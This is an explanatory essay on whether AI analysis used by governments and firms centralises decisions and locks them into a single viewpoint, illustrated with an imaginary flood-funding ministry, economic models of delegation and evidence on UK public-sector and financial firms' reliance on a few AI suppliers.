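# Centralised AI analysis in governments and firms, and the risk of lock-in to one viewpoint

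## How analysis shapes institutional decisions

Leaders of governments and large firms make many decisions about things they never see, so they rely on other people's analysis. A minister who pays for flood walls, for example, relies on maps, forecasts and summaries. AI systems now do part of this work. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reported that British officials use AI to summarise ministers' briefings, and that the government used it to analyse departments' funding bids in the June 2025 Spending Review. Most of his interviewees asked not to be named, so the extent of the practice is hard to judge.

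Central analysis comes from one system, or a few similar ones, that many decision-makers use. The worry is that one way of describing the world could guide many decisions, and that institutions would struggle to give it up even after it had gone wrong. The mechanism is older than AI, and an ordinary budget decision shows how it works.

### A ministry divides its flood money

England's current flood programme will spend £4.2 billion over three years from April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Flood Control*. The ministry in what follows is imaginary and so are its two schemes, but the rules are mostly England's own. (In England itself no minister picks schemes one at a time. The Environment Agency, a public body, manages the allocation, and regional committees consent to the yearly programme.)

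Suppose the minister has £50 million left, enough for one scheme. The first is a wall that would protect 400 large houses beside a river and avoid £200,000 of damage to each. The second would build drains and storage ponds for the Terraces, 1,000 small houses in streets where heavy rain collects, and would avoid £70,000 of damage to each. Both cost £50 million. The ministry ranks them with the formula in the *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy guidance* of April 2026:

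score = (present value of benefits − present value of costs) ÷ government funding

Present value is what sums that fall in different years are worth today. If the government pays the full cost, the wall scores (80 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0.6 and the Terraces (70 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0.4, so the wall ranks higher.

Those figures depend on a count of the homes at risk. The Environment Agency's *National assessment of flood and coastal erosion risk in England 2024* put the number of properties in areas at risk from surface water (rain that overwhelms the drains) at 4.6 million, up 43% from 3.2 million. The agency attributed almost all of the rise to better data, modelling and technology, so the danger had hardly changed. If the ministry had used an older map that showed only 700 of the Terraces' houses at risk, the benefits would have come to £49 million, less than the cost, and the scheme would have dropped out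 before anyone compared it with the wall. The new assessment also leaves out groundwater, because the agency has too little evidence about it. A council may bring its own data, but it must justify any difference from the national figures. This puts the burden of proof on the people nearest the water, who often have the kind of dispersed local knowledge that the economist Friedrich Hayek thought a centre could not easily collect.

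The ministry must also decide who and what counts. Under England's old rules, a project could not claim benefits for homes built after 2012. Defra, the environment ministry, ended that exclusion in its new rules, *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy* (2025). If 200 of the Terraces' houses were built after 2012, the old exclusion cuts the scheme's score to 0.12, even though the rainfall is the same. The new rules still leave some things out. In *New government funding policy* (2025), a notice to residents about one local scheme, the Environment Agency explained that a planned bridleway would get no funding because it does not reduce flood risk, although it remained popular.

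The choice of forecast also affects the decision. *National‐Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders, 2024) compares two sets of flood estimates for Los Angeles County. One came from the First Street Foundation, whose national data many public bodies and insurers use. The other came from the researchers' own model, which traces water through the street drains. The two agreed on only 24% of the properties at risk. For single municipalities, their estimates of the people and property exposed differed by factors of 4 to 18, and they often showed opposite patterns of exposure across social groups. The disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right, and the researchers built one of them. National models are also least accurate in dense cities. But a budget-holder has to use some forecast, and Sanders told Smart Cities Dive that switching data products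 could change where a regional flood manager's budget goes. In the imaginary ministry, a second model that lowered the expected river damage by a quarter would cut the wall's score to 0.2 and put the Terraces first.

A forecast of this kind also contains assumptions about cause and effect. When the Environment Agency estimated future risk, it accounted for climate change but assumed no new buildings or defences. It stated this openly and described the result as a potential for risk to increase, not a prediction. A reader who sees only the mid-century total could easily miss the distinction.

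Even with the map and the forecast fixed, the ranking depends on what the ministry wants to maximise. In *Alternative Risk Metrics to Evaluate Tradeoffs between Efficiency and Equity*, Johnson and Geldner (2023) ranked single-family homes on the Louisiana coast for raising or purchase, using the same $3.64 billion budget each time. One ranking used the monetary value of avoided damage. The other used the same formula but left out the house's replacement cost, so that expensive homes did not count for more. They also tried mixtures of the two, for 51 weightings in all, and only about half of the homes made the list under every one. Starting from the purely monetary ranking, planners could gain about 4.2 percentage points of household protection for each point of avoided damage they gave up. The finding that the objective changes the list is more certain than this ratio, which may not apply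 elsewhere because the results rest on projected risk in a single year, 2070.

Defra's score has the same property. It divides by government funding rather than total cost, so if a water company paid half the bill for the Terraces, the score would double to 0.8 even though the houses, the rain and the total cost had not changed. Defra also requires at least 20% of investment to go to the most deprived fifth of areas, regardless of how schemes rank. The Environment Agency's *Tackling flood risk inequality* (2026) used recent data to confirm the long-established link between deprivation and flood risk.

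| Analysis | Wall | Terraces | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.60 | 0.40 | Wall |
| Older map, with 700 Terraces homes at risk | 0.60 | −0.02 | Wall |
| Homes built after 2012 excluded | 0.60 | 0.12 | Wall |
| Second model, with river damage a quarter lower | 0.20 | 0.40 | Terraces |
| Homes protected per £1 million | 8 | 20 | Terraces |

The minister doesn't see this table, only a summary of perhaps a page. An official could write that the wall returns a net 60p on each pound of government money and the Terraces 40p. A colleague could write that the Terraces scheme protects two and a half times as many homes for the same price. Both statements are accurate, but the first favours the wall and the second favours the Terraces.

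The list of options matters as much as the wording, since ministers rarely choose an option that nobody has presented to them. Under England's old flood funding rules, a project had to move properties from a higher band of risk to a lower one to attract funding. This disadvantaged schemes that reduce risk modestly, such as ponds and woodland that slow the flow of water. Defra has dropped the requirement and expects that in some places such schemes may be affordable options that nobody proposed before because of the funding rules.

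The minister signs at the end, and her right to refuse is as complete as it was before the surveying began. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the standard terms for her position. She has formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, but this is distinct from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and comes with having the information.

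In their model a principal (here the minister) and an agent (her adviser) each try to learn which of several projects is best. She succeeds with probability E and he with probability e. If she learns the answer she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only he learns it he proposes his own favourite, worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. She accepts, since a project picked blind could be much worse. Her expected payoff is

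E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own enquiries

and his proposal carries the day with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose the adviser is informed nine times in ten. If the minister has time to inform herself in half of all cases, he has real authority in 45% of them; if her workload cuts that to one case in ten, his share rises to 81%. No rule has changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes, and in their account the minister who rubber-stamps is acting sensibly.

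Her argument is weaker for the flood ministry. The adviser in the model either knows the projects' payoffs perfectly or knows that he knows nothing, and in the second case he prefers to say so. A flood model with the wrong drains in it still produces a ranking, and nothing in the ranking shows the error. Real authority may also lie with people the minister has never met, such as the officials who chose the map and the formula years earlier without having heard of the Terraces.

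### Viewpoints and biases

An informational viewpoint is the combination of data, categories, causal assumptions, objective and form of presentation that an analysis uses to describe a situation. In the imaginary ministry, a second flood model and a different objective each put the Terraces ahead of the wall. The older map and the older category left the wall in first place, but either would have put the Terraces behind if they had been narrowly ahead. Having a viewpoint is not a flaw, because every analysis has one, including one that a careful official writes by hand.

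The best-known example comes from forestry. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how officials in Prussia and Saxony learned, from the late eighteenth century, to estimate how much timber a forest would yield. The foresters' tables worked well for raising state revenue, but they left out the soil and the forest's other uses, such as leaves for fodder, fruit, bark and roots for medicine, grazing and hunting. Foresters later remade the woods to suit the tables, clearing the undergrowth and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in even rows. The first crop grew very well, but growth declined in the next generation, partly because the plantations did not renew the soil as the old mixed forest had.

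Scott chose a case that failed, but measurement does not always lead to failure. English farmers of the agricultural revolution also measured and experimented, and they developed crop rotations and ways of feeding the soil that kept fields productive. The forestry case supports a narrower claim, that people can have an accurate record of timber and still miss problems that it doesn't cover.

This is why a viewpoint differs from a bias. A bias is a systematic error, such as a table overstating the yield of every stand by a tenth. An inspector who compares that table with the felled logs will find the error. But the inspector would never discover that the table leaves out the soil, because every figure in it could be correct. Likewise, the Louisiana rankings by money and by household used the same homes and flood estimates, and the difference between them did not come from a mistake in either.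 Tests of accuracy, the usual way to check an AI system, therefore catch biases much more readily than omissions.

### The worry in four premises

Ministries had viewpoints before they used AI, but AI could change how many decisions share one viewpoint. Three more terms describe the possible outcomes. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share components. Lock-in means that a dominant viewpoint persists even once it conflicts with the evidence or with people's considered aims. Pluralism means that several independent viewpoints remain in use and each can affect decisions.

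Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, put the worry in a strong form. If AI becomes the single lens for information and decisions, he argued, it necessarily centralises power, and the variety of human judgement may narrow as a result. He also compared a monoculture of method to a monoculture of crop, which does well in the conditions that suit it and badly in others. The warning comes from a sympathiser, since Hassani wants organisations to treat AI as one indivisible whole and to dissolve their separate departments around it. His argument is conceptual and offers no data, and "necessarily" covers several steps that need separate evidence:

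1. AI analysis moves decisions to the centre.
2. The analysis carries one viewpoint, even when the suppliers differ.
3. Reliance on one viewpoint makes decisions worse.
4. The viewpoint persists against contrary evidence.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A ministry that can read every bid in an afternoon may take over choices it used to leave to councils, but a council with the same tools can produce its own flood study and contest the ministry's. Even if the first premise fails in this way, part of the worry remains, because a hundred councils that decide for themselves may all use systems that describe floods similarly.

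In the Los Angeles comparison, two teams modelled the same county and disagreed about most of the properties at risk, so the second premise does not always hold. Whether general-purpose AI models from different companies differ as much is an empirical question. If they do, power could become centralised while the advice to those holding it remained divided.

The harm depends on the third premise. A shared analysis may be better than what it replaces. The Environment Agency's new map, for example, covers the whole country and draws on local studies, and many small authorities could not have built one as good. If a single viewpoint improved most decisions, that would be a reason to centralise, at least until circumstances changed in a way the viewpoint did not cover.

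England's flood rules offer a small example of an established viewpoint that did not persist. Consultees told Defra that the risk bands treated natural schemes unfairly, and Defra removed the bands, included homes built after 2012 and promised to review the new policy in three years. A new government with reasons to criticise the old formula probably made this easier. Still, the viewpoint had governed a national budget, and officials with the power to change it did so after hearing objections from outside the ministry.

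## Whether AI moves decisions to the centre

The premise that AI moves decisions to the centre runs against a famous argument by Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the planner could never gather the necessary knowledge. He was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board could set prices and production targets. Lange expected the board to work by trial and error, revising a price whenever a shortage or surplus appeared.

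Hayek's objection concerned what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows which lorries will travel half empty next week, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't easily put it into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs Hayek's argument, separates the problem of collecting this knowledge from the problem of using it in time. Local conditions keep changing, so a centre that did collect the knowledge might still act too late. Prices avoid both problems. A baker who sees the price of butter rise will use less of it without knowing why butter is scarce.

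Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, because only so much knowledge can be passed on and one mind can handle only so much of it. AI may loosen both limits.

### A head office and two cafés

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled what would follow from "transformative" AI, which could do all the cognitive work that people do. Their predictions are therefore about more capable AI than firms have used so far.

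The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Whoever owns a café controls it in any situation the contracts do not cover. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party what it adds on average, over every order in which the parties could have joined the business. A manager who expects a small share will make little effort, so the choice of owner affects the total proceeds.

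The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, that effort yields 50% more. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that she could realise with her own café and without headquarters.

Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Leaving out a term that is the same under both arrangements, her reward for that effort is

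- λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own them

The fractions come from the orders of joining. In one order out of six, the manager joins when only headquarters is there. In three out of six she joins before headquarters, and then she has only what she owns. If headquarters owns her café, that is nothing. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, and multiplying by six gives Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1. Centralised ownership yields more surplus if

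λ > 1 + 3α

The threshold is 1.6 if a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), and 2.2 if she could realise two-fifths (α = 0.4). Suppose λ is 1.8. At α = 0.2, the manager's reward is 0.30v under central ownership and 0.27v under her own, so the chain should own the cafés. At α = 0.4, her reward under her own ownership rises to 0.37v, so central ownership weakens her incentive.

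That second result doesn't prove that the managers should own the cafés. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out headquarters' effort. Headquarters always has more reason to invest in cafés it owns, and if its investment matters enough, central ownership can produce more even when λ is below the threshold.

So far the model leaves out Hayek's argument, because headquarters can run any café it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore add the manager's local knowledge as a separate asset. They assume that it is inalienable, so only she can own it, and that her café is worthless without it. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with only one manager the other café adds nothing, because the knowledge needed to run it is missing, so there is no gain from coordinating the pair. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, but each manager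 has a stronger one if she owns hers. Local ownership therefore yields more, however large λ is. This result, their Proposition 2, restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of ownership.

### How AI changes the result

AI can undermine the assumption that local knowledge must stay with the manager. It makes written records searchable, learns from transcripts and other traces of skilled work, and finds patterns that nobody on site had noticed. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's analysts, with detailed sales data from every till, can now know this better than the shopkeeper. Once the knowledge is data, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the shop, and the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

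The other change is in how much headquarters can handle. Suppose that a chain has N cafés and its head office can process information about only K of them in time to act. If the managers are alike, centralised ownership yields more surplus when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 20 cafés and an α of 0.2, the threshold is 4.9 if head office can keep up with five of them, 2.4 if it can keep up with ten, and 1.2 if it can keep up with all 20. Only head office's capacity, K, differs between these cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up relevant facts in much larger stores of data. Their formula assumes that a manager gains nothing from working with head office if head office can't keep up with that manager's café. A milder assumption would lower the thresholds for chains whose head office can't keep up with every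 café, but more capacity would still favour the centre.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons decisions might stay local. Machines may still do badly in rare situations that leave little data, the law may require a human decision, and people may want a human to decide, as they do with judges. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. But share of the economy is a poor measure of how much these cases matter to a government, whose hardest decisions often concern rare events, such as a flood worse than any on record.

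The model is about ownership and efficiency. It assumes that the knowledge reaching headquarters is correct, so it cannot represent a head office that coordinates 20 cafés around a mistaken forecast. It also leaves out legitimacy. A ministry does not own a council as a firm owns a branch, and the council's voters may want something different from the ministry. Central control could produce more total value in the model's sense and still take a decision away from the people with the right to make it.

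### Evidence from firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their predictions with case studies and statistics about markets. In the 1980s the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and whether to call in more staff. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically. Central managers, rather than local ones, chose what each store stocked.

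These cases show that a firm can use software to take decisions away from its branches, but not how often firms do so, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose them as striking examples.

The statistics cover far more firms, but they measure firm size and market share, not where decisions are made. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, more in sales than in staff.

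When a chain replaces an independent shop, decisions leave the shop, since the old owner made all of them. But a larger firm does not necessarily control its branches more tightly, and American retailing changed over those decades for many reasons besides computers. Most of the trends also began long before modern AI. A more direct test would be whether firms centralise authority after adopting AI, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as a task for further research.

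Older research on computers did examine who decides inside the firm, and it suggests that the answer depends on the kind of technology. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) treat every employee as choosing between working out an answer and asking someone above. Employees learn to solve the common problems and pass the unusual ones up. When information becomes easier to look up, they can solve more problems themselves, so decisions move down. Easier communication has the opposite effect, because employees pass more problems up and decisions move to the centre.

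The researchers tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers then matched the answers to commercial data on each firm's technology. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which puts a firm's production, stock, orders and finances in one database. They had less in firms with internal networks linking plants to each other and to head office.

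Both relationships were modest. Firms that used the database software in all their plants scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher on plant managers' autonomy than firms that did not use it, while networks were associated with a score about 0.11 lower. (A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.) The researchers thought the differences were worth taking seriously, and found stronger ones when they used indirect methods to separate cause from correlation. They also found that larger firms and multinationals gave their plant managers more autonomy, so the growth of large firms does not prove that their head offices decide more.

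Later studies of data analysis disagree. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and James Omartian, uses Census Bureau data on more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. Predictive analytics means using past data to forecast things such as demand, staffing needs and machine faults. Plants that used more of it had less say over their own decisions. Headquarters took more control of hiring, promotion, pay, advertising and pricing, according to *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary from the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina. Labro explained that the data replaced what only the plant manager used to know, so headquarters had less need to delegate. This closely matches what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict for codified knowledge, and the sample is far larger than their retail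 cases.

Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found the opposite in Switzerland, where organisations that analyse data about their staff had more decentralised operational and strategic decisions than those that don't. His method adjusts for measured differences between the two groups in two ways, so the estimate holds up if either adjustment is right. But it can't rule out unmeasured differences. For instance, organisations that already trusted their employees may have been quicker to give them data.

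Who controls the data may explain the conflict. In the American plants, headquarters decided what data to collect. In the firms that Bloom and colleagues studied, the database gave plant managers information about the whole company that they had previously lacked. If so, the effect of AI on delegation will depend on how an organisation sets it up, and there may be no general tendency towards the centre. But none of these studies set out to test this explanation, and they cover different countries, periods and decisions.

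The effect of generative AI is even harder to classify. It makes information easier to look up, which should move decisions to lower levels, but it also lets a head office digest reports from every branch, which should move them to the centre. It can also take over decisions itself. Bloom and colleagues reasoned about earlier machines that automating routine tasks would leave workers with fewer decisions while managers kept theirs. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI, counted only nine pieces of direct evidence on decision authority in the research it reviewed.

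The studies above also mostly concern private firms. In government, for example, Britain's use of AI to analyse departments' funding bids shows that the centre can use these tools, but not that departments lost control of decisions as a result.

### Tools for the branches

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model assumes that the knowledge worth moving is in the cafés. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb pointed out that head offices have tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, headquarters often has the marketing skill and understands the supply chains, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. If AI can copy headquarters' skills, a franchisee may no longer need headquarters. A restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers with tools that only large companies used to have.

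In the model, such tools raise α, the share of the value that a manager can realise alone. In the example with a λ of 1.8, raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough to give managers a stronger incentive under local ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the model can favour local ownership when headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy. They still expect the centre to have the advantage where the branches depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast AI raises the value of coordination and how fast it raises what a branch can do without it, and neither side has measured these rates.

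Some evidence supports Goldfarb's case that AI equips individuals. He cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He also mentions Amazon Marketplace and Shopify, which supply logistics, payments and analytics to many small sellers who still run their own businesses. He expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did. By late 2024, 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI.

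But organisations with access to the same model may have very different amounts of data. An independent restaurant and a chain of a thousand restaurants can subscribe to the same AI system, yet only the chain can give it the records of a thousand restaurants. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) suggests, as a proposition for others to test, that this kind of advantage could reinforce itself, with effective systems and accumulated data leading to further centralisation. Goldfarb's forecast is conditional. He thinks competition between several models, and rules that permit open models, would limit the power of AI developers.

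He does not treat decentralisation as good in itself. It could also divide people's sources of information and give more people access to dangerous tools. If a hundred councils had capable AI, a ministry might receive well-informed objections from each of them, or the councils might draw up flood plans that send water into each other's streets. λ is meant to measure the second possibility.

### Knowledge that comes from acting

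People gain some local knowledge only by acting, but both sides of this exchange treat knowledge mainly as something that people already have and that AI can copy. A café manager, for example, learns what local customers want by putting a new dish on the menu and seeing who orders it. If head office sets the menu, she never tries the dish, and the sales data don't show who would have bought it.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) interprets Hayek similarly. On this reading, a faster computer does not solve the planner's problem, because the necessary data don't exist in complete form at the start, and people's preferences and techniques change while the plan is running. The paper compares central and dispersed planning in a simulation, but acknowledges that its experiment does not yet include a common problem of discovery.

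Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model captures part of the difficulty. A manager who owns her café has more reason to study local tastes, because what she learns would still earn her money if she broke with the chain. When headquarters takes over, her effort can fall, and the model sets this loss against the gains from coordination. But the model does not include a shrinking supply of knowledge. In it, AI transfers the same asset to headquarters whether the manager has spent the year experimenting or following instructions.

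*From Automation to Augmentation* describes a model in which a firm may leave decisions to its employees even though the AI would decide better, because employees who expect the AI to decide put less effort into their own judgement. A head office that looked only at the accuracy of each decision would overlook this loss of effort.

In some trades, central control produces knowledge that dispersed owners would struggle to get. A chain with a thousand cafés can try a dish in 50 of them and compare the results with the rest, which no single manager could do. This works when trials are cheap and results come quickly, but much less well for flood defences, where a scheme takes years to build and the storm that tests it may not come for decades. A council engineer who has spent several winters unblocking the same drains may know things about them that no one would have thought to record, and a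 ministry can't easily replace that experience with an experiment.

### Local decisions and shared analysis

The debate so far has been about who controls the decision. Dividing the flood ministry's £50 million among a hundred councils would count as decentralisation in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, even if all hundred asked the same AI system which streets are at risk and what they could build there.

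The councils would keep formal authority, but some of the real authority could move to whoever built the system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which concerns AI advice to managers, argues that a system can acquire real authority when it proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. The councils might still reach different decisions, because their streets differ, they would ask different questions, and some would add facts that the system lacked. But they would all share the system's description of the problem and any gaps in it.

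Measures of who owns a firm or makes its decisions would not detect whether decision-makers have come to see things the same way. In Bloom and colleagues' study, plant managers gained autonomy in firms where everyone used a common database, but a survey of who decides cannot show whether they also began to see their plants in the same way. Shopify's sellers likewise make their own choices using analytics from one company. Goldfarb counts the wide diffusion of AI as a force against central power, which may well be true for formal decisions. But diffusion could also carry a single analysis to more decision-makers than any head office ever controlled, depending on how many of them use the same suppliers.

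## How much governments and firms rely on the same AI suppliers

Decision-makers who use the same few suppliers are more likely to share one analysis, but this depends partly on what those suppliers provide. A council might rent computing power from one company, use a language model made by another, and reach the model through an application written by its own staff. The rented computers don't affect the content of the analysis. The model does, and so does the application, which supplies the model's instructions and documents. Sharing a cloud provider is therefore weaker evidence of a shared viewpoint than sharing a model.

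How people use the output also matters. An assistant that tidies a minister's letter is less likely to change a flood scheme than one that summarises the evidence, forecasts the damage or recommends a site.

### From drafting to deciding

Drafting is the best-documented use of AI in British government. Cabinet Office's *Assist* describes a tool that helps government communicators brainstorm, write first drafts and review their work, drawing on their profession's policies and standards. *Redbox*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a more general assistant that could shorten speeches and turn rough notes into sentences. At the time of the record, more than 2,000 people in DSIT, the Cabinet Office and No 10 were using it. Officials also told Dunn that text from a language model had entered an Act of Parliament, a fact they had decided not to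 publicise. How much this matters depends on whether the model's text affected the substance of the policy or only put into words what ministers had already settled.

Redbox could also summarise documents and group ideas into themes. Grouping is closer to decision-making, because the groups affect what a busy reader notices. Another government tool, Consult, does the same for public consultations. The government says Consult sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). The tool reportedly took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work.

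That comes to about half a penny per response. If the 22 hours were the total staff time, the experts had less than two seconds for each response, so they can't have reread them all. They could have checked the list of themes or a sample of the responses. A sample would soon show whether the tool often put complaints about sewage under the wrong heading, but it would be much less likely to reveal a missing heading. If 30 people along one river had described a problem that nobody else mentioned, a random sample of 500 responses would miss all 30 about three times in four.

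Officials working by hand would also need a list of themes and would take far longer. But someone would read each letter, so the team would have more chances to notice what the list omits.

The most prominent British example of AI forecasting is the Bank of England, which according to Dunn uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions. But machine learning covers many kinds of statistical model, including ones that institutions build themselves, so this example is not evidence that the Bank shares a supplier with other organisations.

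There is little evidence that ministers take recommendations from chatbots, and some evidence against it. Peter Kyle, the previous technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on. In response to a freedom of information request made in April 2026, the government said that his successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. Both have said they use AI privately.

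The answer is evidence against ministers asking chatbots what to do. It is weaker evidence that the advice they receive is free of AI, because a government spokesperson told Tech.eu that a range of AI tools support the work ministers direct. The spokesperson added that ministers make the final decisions, but the imaginary flood minister also made the final decision while working from a one-page summary.

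### Whose models Whitehall uses

Ten of eleven AI tools in the Cabinet Office use models from US firms, according to a report in November 2026. A minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track which models it uses, so it is hard to tell whether the Cabinet Office is typical.

"US firms" could mean one company or several. Ten tools would be close to an algorithmic monoculture if they all used the same model, but might not be if they drew on four companies' models. Redbox let its users switch between models, so an official could compare two models' summaries of the same documents, though this protects against a single viewpoint only if officials do so. The government has since retired Redbox, which had reached more than 6,000 users, and officials now have commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot.

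The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge argued that when a British department or hospital trust deploys AI, it increasingly does so through a single foreign vendor's platform, on terms that can change without British consent. Its argument was about power over suppliers, and it gave no count of platforms. In July 2026, a Commons committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, and later limits on access to OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

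Losing access to an AI model is a different problem from adopting its viewpoint. A ministry that suddenly lost its supplier would be left without the model's analysis, but it would no longer risk sharing a viewpoint with the model's other users. Both problems can arise when a foreign government or company decides which models a ministry can choose from.

Figures on cloud computing are less relevant to the risk of lock-in to one viewpoint than the evidence on models, though they look more alarming. In 2023/24, 95% of British public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud services, the vast data centres that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out. The Next Web (2026), which took the figure from an analysis by the trade publication Computer Weekly, put the share at 99% when it included software that runs on those services. Of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology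 suppliers, £9.9 billion went to the cloud companies or their resellers. A long outage at one of these companies could stop much of the state working at once. But two departments on the same cloud can still run different models and reach different conclusions.

Governments that want more domestic suppliers have started with different parts of the AI supply chain. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two winners of a £180 million programme to buy from British AI firms. One will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and the other aims to make the state's computing cheaper and more efficient. As the Cabinet Office described them, neither job is to build a new general-purpose model, so the state could buy more from British firms and still get its analysis from the same few models. The European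 Union has focused more on training models. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including four "gigafactories" for training complex models.

### Central platforms in other countries

The United States government offers models from several suppliers on its central AI platforms. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, launched USAi in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil that December with only Google's Gemini, then announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. Suppliers join and leave such platforms, so these early line-ups may have changed.

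A small agency that could have afforded only one contract benefits from a platform with four suppliers. But a single office now chooses which models the platform offers everybody, and many employees may keep using the first one they see. The number of models on offer is therefore only an upper limit on the variety in use.

Even a list of the models in use can hide reliance on the same suppliers. Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages. It has built versions of SEA-LION by further training models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. A ministry that adopted one of these versions would count as the customer of a local developer, although much of the model's capability would come from training by an American or Chinese company. The definition of algorithmic monoculture includes shared components for this reason.

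### What British financial firms report

Financial regulators have collected better figures on firms' reliance on AI suppliers than most governments have on their own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, have surveyed firms four times. The Bank of England published the results of the last two rounds in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024 and 2026).

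| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | about 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality AI systems from third parties | 35% (reported) | 53% |
| Three largest model suppliers' share | 44% | 54% |

Third parties are outside suppliers, and high-materiality systems are those that matter most to a firm. The 2026 figures appear in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. All four measures rose, but the regulators changed the questions and the group of firms between rounds, which may account for some of the increase. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the 196 firms that took part, not the whole sector. Most of the detailed findings come from only 105 of those firms.

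In the 2026 figures, outside suppliers provide 39% of all AI systems but 53% of the high-materiality ones, where a mistake would do the most harm. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total and 62% of the high-materiality ones, so a few purchasing decisions at big banks or insurers could shift the totals.

Firms also know less about the AI systems they buy. They reportedly claimed a deep understanding of 77% of the systems they had built, but only 24% of those they had bought. In 2024, 46% of firms had said that they only partly understood the AI they used. For highly material systems from third parties, 81% of firms relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. A bank in this position can still check a credit model's predictions against later defaults, but it will find it much harder to learn which kinds of borrower the training data left out, because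 the vendor holds that information.

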